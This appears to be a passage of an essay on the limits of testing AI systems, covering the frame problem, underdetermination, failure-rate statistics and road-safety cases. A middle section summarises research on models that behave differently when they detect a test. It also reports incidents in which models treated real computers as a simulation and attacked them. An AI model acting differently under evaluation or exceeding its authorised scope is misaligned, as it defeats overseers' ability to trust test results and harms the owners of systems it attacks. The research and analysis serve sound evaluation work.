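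The story is probably untrue. The brothers call it a "legend", and *Detecting Tanks*, an attempt to trace it, notes that they give no source. Fraser (1998) tells it with the weather reversed and says it may be apocryphal. Minsky told a version in which the two rolls of film had been processed differently. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting afterwards that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If he remembered correctly, the story may have grown out of his suggestion, and the second set of photographs may never have existed. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a longer investigation, also concludes that it probably never happened.

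In a better documented case from 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They found that a network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals' X-rays than in others', so a network could use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. In three of five comparisons, the pneumonia networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

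### From training cases to test cases

The regress argument gives a hospital little reason to distrust a system that passes its tests. According to the argument, programs made of rules will fail in open-ended situations. If that is right, a reasonably varied test should catch many of the failures. The argument also doesn't obviously apply to a system that doesn't recognise its situation by following rules.

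The generalisation argument is different because it applies to any finite set of examples, including a test. Two networks can agree on every training case and every test case and still differ on other cases. In the tank story, the held-back photographs were new to the network, but they came from the same two days as the training photographs, so a network that detected tanks and one that detected sunshine would have received the same perfect score.

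The discharge model could pass its test in the same way. Suppose that, in both the training records and the 500 test cases, every patient with a walking frame who lived above the third floor had a broken lift or no lift. One version of the model might have learned that such patients need a working lift, and another that anyone with a walking frame who lives that high up should be kept in hospital. Both would make the same recommendations throughout the test, but once somebody repaired the lift for the man on the fourth floor, only the second version would still keep him in hospital.

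The argument doesn't show that the second version is likely. The brothers wrote that the few success stories they knew of came from researchers who trained many networks and publicised the one that did best on some additional test cases. That selection removes networks that make mistakes on those cases. How far the hospital should trust the chosen network on other cases depends on what else the hospital knows about how such networks learn, so step 4 of the main argument applies here.

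### Do language models face the frame problem?

There is a good case that learning dissolves the frame problem. The problem arose for programs that, like Dennett's robots, stored facts separately and had to search them for the relevant ones. In language models, as Millière and Buckner explain, a mechanism called attention updates the representation of each word, or piece of a word, by combining information from the surrounding text, weighted by how much each part matters. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can connect "it" to "class". The model learns how to set these weights in training, without anyone writing rules for them. It also doesn't stall outside the room like Dennett's third robot, because it does roughly a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, whichever facts matter.

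Dreyfus's later work gives this view some support. He held that the frame problem does not arise for creatures whose experience has shaped how they respond to a situation. In a 2002 paper, he wrote that simulated neural networks share crucial structural features of the intentional arc. Someone could accept almost everything he said about skill and conclude that training gives a language model something similar.

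Others would say that learning only moves the problem, because somebody still has to supply examples in which the right facts make a difference. In the 1992 edition of his book, quoted in *Summarizing 20th century discussions*, Dreyfus wrote that when a network learns from examples chosen by a person, it is the person "who is furnishing the intelligence". This is less true of language models, which first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text that nobody selected to teach relevance. People did write that text, however, and other people later rank the models' answers.

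Millière and Buckner describe a more recent doubt of this kind, raised by some sceptics who hold that language models succeed on cases close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. The sceptics cite small changes to familiar puzzles that made models fail. Much of this evidence comes from models several generations old, so it is a poor guide to how often current ones fail. But if the sceptics are right about the pattern, a model will handle stairs and missing carers well, because people have written a lot about both, and will be least reliable about circumstances that hardly anyone has written about. A fixed amount of calculation ensures that the model answers quickly, but the answer may still fail to take the right facts into account.

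A third group thinks that relevance depends on having a body and needs. Dreyfus argued in 2007 that things matter to us because of our size, our ways of moving, our desires and our culture. A computer would therefore need a detailed model of a body like ours before it could learn to act intelligently in our world, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building such a model. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued in 2024 that living things can pick out what is relevant because they have to keep themselves alive, and that no algorithm can do the same.

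Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 reply in which Mollo and Millière argued that an internal state can represent something in the world if training selected it for doing so. Training a model on people's preferences between answers favours internal states that help it get the facts right. On this view, whether a model represents the world depends on what its training rewarded. It doesn't need a body or senses, and having them wouldn't be enough.

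A model can represent stairs and still miss when they matter, so this doesn't fully answer Dreyfus. But uptake concerns decisions, so the discharge model can show uptake of the lift without having been tired. The lack of a body matters for the hospital only if it leads to wrong decisions, for instance because people rarely write down how hard it is to carry shopping while using a walking frame. Whether it does is an empirical question, and language models already do a great deal of intelligent work without bodies. Learning seems to have solved the problem of speed, so I think the remaining disagreement is over how reliably learned systems pick out unfamiliar factors, which is still an open question.

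### A benchmark for the frame problem

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure how well language models cope with the frame problem. Oka told each model that it was a city guide and gave it ten facts. The facts included that an apartment building might collapse at any moment, a car had broken down in the street, trains were running late, mimosa was in bloom and a shopping mall was giving away ice cream. A visitor wanted to go to the library, and the model had to say which facts affected the route and which it could ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt then added roadworks, a closed path near the café and a request to take the train to a museum after the library. That request made the late trains important, though they hardly mattered for the trip to the library.

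Oka ran the prompt, without worked examples, five times on each of 13 models, one of them a compressed copy of another. GPT-4o graded the answers out of 60, giving up to ten points each for selecting relevant information, modelling the situation, logic, adaptability, planning the route and clarity. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 53.6, followed by GPT-4o itself with 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash with 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 41.0. The other nine were small models whose weights anyone can download. The best of them, Microsoft's Phi-3, scored 28.0, and four scored below 6. Oka concludes that some of the leading models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem.

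The ranking is plausible, but the scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4o was the only grader and marked its own answers, though Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. Phi-3 scored 28 and its compressed copy scored 19, although Oka describes their answers as identical on the surface. If they were, the grader's marks for the same answer could differ by nine points, more than the gap between the top two models. Oka acknowledges that the grading needs checking against human judges.

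The prompt also contains no map, so nobody can tell from it whether the unsafe building is near the route. A competent guide would have to ask. Oka's grading criteria also don't specify which of the ten facts a guide should use. GPT-4o criticised its own answers for treating flashing windows in a distant building as relevant on only some runs, but without an agreed human answer, it is unclear which runs were right.

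A better benchmark could fix all these problems. It could include a map and have experienced guides decide which facts matter. It could also check the route each model chose as well as the facts it called relevant, since a model can mention a fact without acting on it, as the car-wash answers showed. Oka's prompt lists ten facts for the model to sort, a task small enough that Dennett's third robot could have finished it in time. A better benchmark could bury the important facts in hundreds of pages and not mention relevance at all.

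Even so, Dreyfus would call the improved benchmark a micro-world, because its designers would still have chosen which facts could matter. It could show that one model handles those facts better than another, or that a model often misses facts that guides notice. Good results on it would be strong evidence against the claim that machines always fail at such tasks. But they could not show that a model would cope with whatever else might happen in a city, such as the library closing early for a funeral, unless there were an independent reason to think the tested facts were representative of the rest.

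### Two claims that people run together

Dreyfus's critique encourages people to conflate the claim that machines cannot grasp context with the claim that tests cannot certify that a machine grasps it. Either claim could be true without the other.

The first claim has fared badly. In the mid-1960s Dreyfus said that no computer could yet play decent chess, and soon afterwards he lost to a program called Mac Hack. He protested that he had never said a computer would never play chess. Many of his predictions held up for decades, but language models have made it much harder to argue that computers are incapable of common sense. Millière and Buckner report that the best models match or surpass people on many tests of complex reasoning, and current models are far more capable than those Oka tested in 2025. If grasping context means deciding as a competent person would, each improvement in the models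 counts against the claim. Someone can still argue that a machine doesn't grasp context as a person does, because it has no body and nothing to care about.

The second claim doesn't depend on machines performing badly. Suppose the hospital's old model made 20 mistakes on its 500 test cases and a new one makes none. The hospital has good reason to prefer the new model, but the test can no longer distinguish a model that would respond properly to every future patient from one that will miss the next broken lift, because both would get full marks. The hospital could write harder cases, but if a model passed all of those, the same two possibilities would remain.

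Knowing more about what a model has learned could help. Millière and Buckner discuss a case in which researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could recover the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they changed its record of one square, its next move changed to suit the altered board. This looked like good evidence that the network had learned how the game works, but later research suggested that it relied on a large collection of separate rules of thumb, some of which conflicted. Even though Othello has fixed rules and only 64 squares, the network's success at predicting legal moves was compatible with both accounts.

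## Underdetermination: what passing a finite test leaves open

Step 4 of the argument is that nothing else known about a system guarantees that it treats untested factors as a person would. The test results can't guarantee this either, because decision rules that agree on all 500 of the hospital's test patients can differ on others. If none of those patients went home during a carers' strike, the results don't show whether the model takes account of strikes. If the hospital added a strike to the test, the results still wouldn't show what the model does when the police close a road.

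Even if nothing mattered except the forty home circumstances on the hospital's list, each present or absent, a decision rule would have to give an answer, "discharge" or "keep in", for each of about 1.1 trillion combinations. Testing 500 different combinations fixes only 500 of those answers, and the number of rules that fit all 500 still has about 330 billion digits. For any untested combination, exactly half of these rules give "discharge" and half give "keep in". To expect one answer more than the other, the hospital needs a reason to think that some of the rules are more likely than others.

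### Goodman's grue

Preferring one rule because it is more natural requires saying what makes a rule natural, and the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how hard that is. He invented a colour word, "grue", which depends on a date, say 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before then, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that induction requires distinguishing "projectible" predicates, which we may extend to new cases, from the rest.

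Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers several attempts to say what is wrong with grue, including the complaint that it refers to a time. Goodman answered that green would also refer to a time for people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is grue with the two colours exchanged. They would have to define green as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen".

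Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this solution is inadequate too. Even if entrenchment worked for emeralds, it would only show the hospital which rule people are entitled to expect, and the model may have learned another one.

Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, offered a different answer in 1975. He held that we may extend any property from examined things to unexamined ones, unless we know that the examined things would have lacked it if nobody had examined them. The emeralds in our collections would still have been green if nobody had looked at them before 2030, so they would not have been grue. We can therefore expect other emeralds to be green. This works because we know that looking at a stone doesn't change its colour, but we can't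 assume that a model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.

### When behaviour depends on being tested

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies systems whose behaviour can depend on signs of a test. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether a system acts as people intend, but the reasoning carries over to uptake. It makes three assumptions:

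1. Testers observe the system in only a limited set of interactions.
2. The system is flexible enough to respond to signs that it is in a test, such as the format of the questions.
3. Among the policies the system might be following, at least two produce the same behaviour throughout the test and different behaviour elsewhere.

Passing the test therefore shows only that the system's policy is one of those that would pass. For example, Santos-Grueiro built a small language model that complied perfectly when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, but followed a different policy when told that it was in real use.

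The proof is short because the third assumption nearly implies the conclusion. If two policies behave identically throughout a test, its results can't distinguish them. The theorem doesn't show that a particular model has a hidden second policy, and Santos-Grueiro denies that good behaviour in a test implies deception. A model's behaviour may also depend on signs of testing without any strategy, for instance because the model can only handle questions laid out as tidily as those in tests. If a system were too simple to respond to such signs, testers might be able to identify its policy.

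Ordinary training easily produced a network with special behaviour for tests, which Santos-Grueiro offers as a reply to the objection that training favours simple policies and would avoid such needless complexity. But that training was meant to produce this behaviour, so the example shows that a network can learn it, not how often it arises when nobody is trying to produce it.

Another result in the paper is of more practical use to testers. A system can treat tests differently only if something it observes gives the test away. Let I be the amount of information that its observations carry about whether it is in a test or in real use, when the two are equally likely beforehand. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action. Then

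V ≤ √(2I)

where I is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. If nothing gives the test away, I is zero and the system must behave the same overall in both settings. But even small clues leave room for a difference. If I is 0.005, which is less than a hundredth of a bit, the formula limits V to 0.1, and the limit is tighter for rare actions. An action that a model takes in 2% of test cases could still occur in 5% of real ones. Even a perfectly disguised test would support only a claim about overall rates, because rare circumstances could still be missing from it.

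### The test setting as a contextual factor

Whether a case is part of a test is a contextual factor like any other. It should make no difference to the discharge model, because the nurse would keep the man on the fourth floor in hospital whether or not an inspector was watching. In other work it matters a great deal. For example, breaking into a computer is fine as part of a security exercise but otherwise a crime.

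Every case in a test is part of a test, so testers can't vary this factor as they would vary the lift. They can only hide the fact that it is a test or change the signs of it. There is some evidence that the signs matter. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after being trained on texts describing evaluation procedures. This suggests that awareness of testing can make a model look safer than it is.

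In the four security incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, models whose instructions described a simulation made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

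The clearest evidence comes from an incident involving a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took the responses the model had received from other computers during the incident and showed them one at a time, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such a sign at only about 1% of its steps. It described what it saw as part of the simulation at 72% of steps and didn't address whether it was real at the remaining 27%.

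Some of this gap may be reasonable. The copies had no instructions telling them they were in a simulation, and a person who believes a fire alarm is a drill will also discount a little smoke. But a competent person would have checked as the signs accumulated, and the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

The model could therefore recognise a decisive fact in isolation and still fail to take it into account during a task. A tester who asked it to interpret single pieces of evidence would have overestimated how much it took in. The length of the task mattered too. When researchers inserted a reminder of which systems the exercise covered, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if three of its own steps came in between. The original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, much longer than a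 typical test question takes.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation and ran other models in it. Two newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this version. The results therefore make it hard to tell whether a model discounts evidence that its situation is real or has correctly noticed that the evidence is fake. Only the first would be dangerous outside the test.

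### Proof instead of testing

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) points out that we trust a sorting program because someone can prove that it will put any list in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly. Agarwal argues that no procedure can do the same for alignment in general. An ideal procedure would never approve a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a reasonable time. A procedure can meet any two of these requirements, but not all three. For example, a procedure that approves every system is quick and never rejects an aligned one.

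Agarwal gives two independent reasons. The first is that checking even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The second is that a fast procedure can try only a limited set of inputs, and Agarwal assumes that for any such set there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same output for every input in it.

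Agarwal's simplest example shows how much depends on that assumption. Each system reads a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above the system's cut-off. A system counts as aligned if its cut-off is at most 0.05. Systems with cut-offs of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers in between, so tests elsewhere can't separate them. But if a tester knows that every system has a single cut-off, one test at 0.05 can settle infinitely many cases, because a "yes" there guarantees a "yes" for every larger number. Agarwal's general proof avoids this by letting the limit for alignment fall in a gap between the numbers the tester has already chosen.

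Other results concern what a computer can decide at all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) adapts several of them to alignment, including a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for discharge programs. For any program P, they could write a discharge program that first runs P and, if P stops, recommends what the nurses would. This discharge program is correct only if P stops, so the checker would reveal whether P stops, for any P, which Turing proved impossible.

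Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program. People can still verify particular programs, and have done so for some sorting programs. The theorem also applies only to programs that can use unlimited memory. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited inputs and numerical precision, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can, in principle, check one fixed, finite system. The impossibility result applies to a guarantee covering every possible finite system, and to a general method for telling whether a system that rewrites itself will remain safe. A discharge model that stays the same between updates raises neither problem. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that whether a particular system actually fails outside its tests is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer.

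In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) consider networks with a fixed number of layers, which always finish their calculations. If the input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. For a patient record of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, the number of inputs has 2,409 digits, so nobody could check them in practice. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems out of parts already proved safe, or passing every output through a "judge" program that replaces unacceptable ones.

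They admit that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. For the discharge model, the judge would have to decide correctly about every possible record. If step 1 is right, the nurses can't write down everything a program would need to do this. The hospital could train a judge on the nurses' decisions, but it would then have to find out whether the judge overlooked anything.

A sufficiently restricted system avoids this problem, as the discharge model would if its only input were nine tick-box answers. Großmann thinks general guarantees are unattainable but likewise accepts that people may solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions.

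### Does the argument prove too much?

The strongest objection to this argument is that if underdetermination prevented us from certifying AI systems, it would seem to prevent us from certifying anything. Regulators approve drugs after trials on a few thousand people, engineers open bridges after loading them in a few ways, and medical boards license surgeons who have passed a limited number of exams. In each case someone could invent a grue-style rival hypothesis, such as that a drug is safe until 2030 and poisonous afterwards.

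Nobody certifies the universal claim in these cases either. A drug trial supports claims about how often the drug helps or harms people like those in the trial, and regulators keep collecting reports after they approve it. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a longer trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Finite samples can also put statistical bounds on an AI system's failure rate, so the cases are alike in this respect.

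They differ in what people know besides the test results. A sound steel beam that has carried 40 tonnes will carry 30 tonnes in the same position, so one test covers all lighter loads, just as one test was enough for systems with a single cut-off. Engineers know from physics why this holds and when to stop relying on it, for example after years of corrosion. Biology supports a similar inference for drugs, because patients share most of their organs and enzymes with the people in the trial, and nothing in the body responds to the year being 2030. No surgical examination includes a fire in the operating theatre, but examiners can safely assume that a surgeon would notice the smoke, because they share a human nature. Hospitals also know how people tend to fail, so they can limit working hours before tiredness causes a mistake.

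This knowledge is fallible. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for wind making the deck twist. Engineers can overlook a relevant factor, as testers of AI systems can, so the difference is one of degree, though still large. Once engineers understood the collapse, they could look for the same weakness in other designs by testing scale models in wind tunnels.

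The discharge model has no known equivalent of the rule about lighter loads. If it keeps a patient in hospital who has a broken lift, no carer and four flights of stairs to climb, it may still discharge someone whose only problem is the lift. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, which a system would probably fail if the claim were false. Physics helps bridge engineers design such tests because it predicts where a weak bridge would give way. To do the same for the discharge model, the hospital would need to know which kinds of factors the model was likely to ignore.

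### Training data and evidence from inside the model

Training on human data is the best candidate for filling this gap. Language models learn from the writing of people who say "green" and not "grue", and who mention lifts because they need to get upstairs. It would be surprising if a model trained on such text agreed with the nurses about all 500 patients and then began to decide differently in 2030. The experiments on verb agreement also showed that models can pick the rule people use when the training examples fit another rule equally well. The hospital therefore has some reason to expect sensible behaviour in cases it hasn't tested, especially if they resemble what people often write about.

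But a model can also learn accidental patterns from human data, as the pneumonia networks did when they learned to recognise hospitals. Human data is also only part of its training. Anthropic notes that many of its training exercises are simulated, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Nurses learn mostly on real wards, so a hospital would hardly think to check them for this tendency. A model's history is so different from a person's that shared human nature is a poor guide to its behaviour.

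Developers know something about how training affects these tendencies, but so little that they would have trouble vouching for a model's behavior in situations they haven't tested. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. That version scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, while the released model scored 4.1. Anthropic had earlier left such exercises out of the released model's training, and its tests at the time showed only a small worsening, within the normal variation between training runs. Later, even with full access to the training records, it could not find a single root cause of the bias.

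Evidence from inside a model could help because two systems with identical outputs may reach them by different internal calculations. Santos-Grueiro recommends collecting such evidence but does not claim that current tools can give robust guarantees. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's tools gave only weak indications that what the model wrote sometimes differed from its internal state, and one of the tools can produce false explanations. Such findings may still be useful as a practical safeguard.

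To overturn step 4, evidence about a model's internals would have to cover factors that nobody has named. A researcher can look for a model's internal representation of a broken lift only after thinking of lifts. The researcher would need a more general finding, for instance that the discharge model uses a single mechanism to work out whether a patient could manage at home, and that every recommendation depends on it. The researcher would also have to show that the mechanism works for circumstances absent from both the training data and the test. Anthropic's investigation produced no such evidence, even though Anthropic had built the model.

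## Failure rates: what random sampling can bound

A hospital can estimate how often the discharge model makes mistakes with a short calculation, even if it doesn't know how the model works. It has to test the model on patients picked at random from the wards where it will be used, and it needs a grader who catches every mistake.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the model misses a relevant factor in a share p of cases. One randomly chosen case is then clean with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, so that a miss in one makes a miss in another no more or less likely, the probability that n cases are all clean is

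(1 − p)^n

If the model's miss rate is 0.1%, the chance of finding no misses in a random sample of 3,000 patients is just under 5%. So if the hospital checks 3,000 patients and finds no misses, either the miss rate is below 0.1% or the hospital got a result that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring.

Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the general rule. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. Testing n cases with no misses therefore gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. For the 500 patients in the hospital's original test, the limit would be 0.6%.

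The rule doesn't depend on what is inside the model, so it works equally well for a neural network, a nurse or a machine that tosses coins. It doesn't need a list of factors either, because broken lifts and closed roads appear in a random sample about as often as they do in patients' lives. Underdetermination also matters little here. Countless decision rules still fit all 3,000 cases, but a decision rule that went wrong in 1% of the hospital's cases would almost certainly have gone wrong at least once in the sample.

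A 95% confidence level allows a 1 in 20 chance of a false pass, and the hospital can raise that chance without noticing by testing repeatedly. If it tested 20 models that each missed a factor in exactly 0.1% of cases, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed no misses. The same problem arises if the hospital finds a miss, retrains the model and tests it on the same 3,000 patients, because the developers have now fitted the model to the test.

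Even a model with a miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 cases without a miss. The hospital can allow a few misses if it accepts a weaker bound on the miss rate, about 4.7/n after one miss and 6.3/n after two.

### A clean test of a flawed model

A surgical department that sends home 31 patients a day would take about 14 weeks to collect 3,000 cases. Suppose it does so, finds no misses and certifies a miss rate below 0.1%. The model may still ignore broken lifts completely. If a broken lift decides one discharge in 10,000, the chance that even one such case appears among the 3,000 is

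1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%

so the test would probably contain no broken lift at all.

Suppose the model ignores nine factors, each of which decides one case in 10,000, and no two of them occur together. Its miss rate is then 0.09%, and it would still pass the test without a miss about 7% of the time. The hospital's certificate would be correct, since 0.09% is below 0.1%, but the universal claim would be false because the model ignores nine factors that decide cases.

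To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 factor at least once, the hospital would need about 30,000 patients, which would take more than two and a half years. That sample would probably still miss a factor that decides one case in 100,000. The limit 3/n shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero, and a single miss would make the universal claim false.

The bound also doesn't reflect how serious the misses are. At 0.1%, the department could have 11 misses a year. Those patients might stay a night longer than they need to, or they might go home to a flat where nobody can reach them. The hospital could apply the same rule to only the misses that put someone in danger, but it would presumably want a much lower limit for those. Certifying a rate below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 cases with no such miss, or about 26 years of patients.

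### The chance of something new

The hospital might also want to know how likely the next patient is to have a circumstance that never came up in the test. Statisticians call this probability the *missing mass*. To estimate it, the tester divides the number of kinds of case that appeared exactly once by the total number of cases in the test. Alan Turing devised this method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

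Suppose the hospital sorts its 3,000 patients by the circumstance that decided each discharge, and 60 of these circumstances came up only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is then 60/3,000, or 2%. To see why, take one patient out of the sample and check whether his circumstance appears among the other 2,999. It will be missing only if it came up exactly once in the whole sample. Repeating this for every patient gives 60 whose circumstance does not appear among the others. The next patient to arrive is much like the one taken out, so his circumstance should be new about 2% of the time.

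The estimate can be well off. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the method to study which facts a model is likely to invent, and they quote a guarantee that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved in 2003. If M is the true missing mass, GT the estimate and N the number of cases, then with probability at least 1 − γ

|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05. With 3,000 cases the right-hand side is about 0.09, so the hospital's estimate of 2% would show only that the missing mass is below about 11%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 257,000 cases, or nearly 23 years of patients. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, so the actual error will often be much smaller, but the hospital can't certify a smaller error without assuming something about its patients.

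Each of the 60 one-off circumstances was new to the rest of the sample, so they also show how the model handles novelty. If it got all 60 right, the zero-failure bound suggests that it misses at most about 5% of circumstances that are new to the test. This estimate is rough, and a circumstance can be new to the test but common in the model's training data. Still, it is direct evidence about factors nobody listed, which a checklist can't provide.

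All this depends on how the hospital sorts the cases into kinds. If it files everything under "access to the home" or "care at home", no kind will appear just once and the estimate will be zero. If it treats each patient's exact circumstances as a separate kind, every case will be unique and the estimate will be 100%. Both figures are arithmetically correct. A useful sorting would group cases that the model treats in the same way, but the hospital doesn't know which cases those are.

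In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from unseen kinds of case to include rarely seen ones. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of all kinds seen fewer than τ times, where the tester chooses τ. With τ = 1, it is the missing mass. Pal and colleagues calculated it for wrist-sensor recordings that a program uses to tell walking from falling or climbing stairs, and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. In both cases, kinds seen fewer than five times made up about 95% of the probability. They conclude that large blind spots are a general property of deployed machine learning.

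The agreement between the two figures is less impressive than it looks. The sensor data contained 1,674 recordings of 12 activities, about 140 each on average, and the 95% figure appeared only after Pal and colleagues subdivided the activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity. In a second set of sensor data, the blind-spot mass rose each time the number of kinds increased, from 14 to 44 and then to 78. With 275 admissions and a great many possible diagnoses, most diagnoses were bound to be rare. The results also don't use Good-Turing estimation, despite the paper's subtitle. The calculation uses each kind's share of the sample as its probability, so it assigns zero probability to kinds that never appeared and leaves out the missing mass.

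Pal and colleagues also say that blind-spot mass puts a ceiling on accuracy. Their formula splits overall accuracy into accuracy on well-covered kinds of case and accuracy on the rest, each weighted by how common those cases are. This gives a ceiling only if the system does badly on the rest. A model that has learned why stairs matter could do well on a type of staircase it has encountered only twice. The measure is still a useful warning that a good average may rest on very few examples of most kinds of case.

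### Koopman's billion miles

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, examined the limits of testing cars on the road and fixing each problem as it appears in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop. He supposes that a car has a critical mishap once every 100 million miles. To confirm that rate, he says, the developer should drive three to ten times that distance. The lower figure, 300 million miles, is the zero-failure bound again, applied to miles instead of patients. The higher figure is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

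Koopman then imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, or about 1,000 times in a billion miles of testing. The benefit to the developer depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
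| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

The developer can find and fix everything in the first case, but in the second, a billion miles and about 1,000 successful repairs make the car 1% better. The second distribution has what statisticians call a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare events are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the total.

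Sampling measures the failure rate accurately in both cases. A thousand surprises are enough to show that one occurs about every million miles. A heavy tail makes it hard to lower that rate by repairing one fault at a time, and the developer remains unaware of nearly all the remaining faults. The developer can tell which case applies by counting how often surprises repeat. Almost no kind would appear exactly once if there were 100 kinds, whereas with 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of kinds seen only once, giving a Good-Turing estimate of 99% for the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind.

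Koopman's numbers are illustrations, and in 2018 he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" when he applied the term to the real world. He has since become more confident. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that many rare cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed post, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, then drive on when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set will contain people, poles and stop signs, but it may lack the combination that matters. The broken lift also matters only in combination with other facts.

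He also compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets to learn what they pay would probably never see a jackpot, which has odds of about one in 292 million. Their data would be accurate for nearly every ticket but would not include the prize that people buy tickets to win.

The essay argues that if a car handles a situation badly and its equipment wasn't faulty, it must have had too little training on that situation, which makes the situation an edge case. By this reasoning, no mistake can count against the theory. Whether road hazards have a heavy tail depends on how often they recur, and developers' own fault logs would be the best evidence of that.

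### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is a real example with a long record. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator of vehicle safety. They were adding about two million miles a week. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports a total of 127 million by the end of September.

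American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted that December, traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, this feature treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so they moved off.

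Waymo sent out a fix for its robotaxis' failure to stop for school buses between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. An NHTSA official noted in an email to Waymo that the school district in Austin, Texas, had by then complained of 19 incidents (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The fix had passed Waymo's validation, but The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three more incidents in Austin after Waymo had finished installing it. The Autopian's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Not Stopping For School Buses* later reported that Austin's bus cameras had recorded 24 incidents, followed by another in January 2026.

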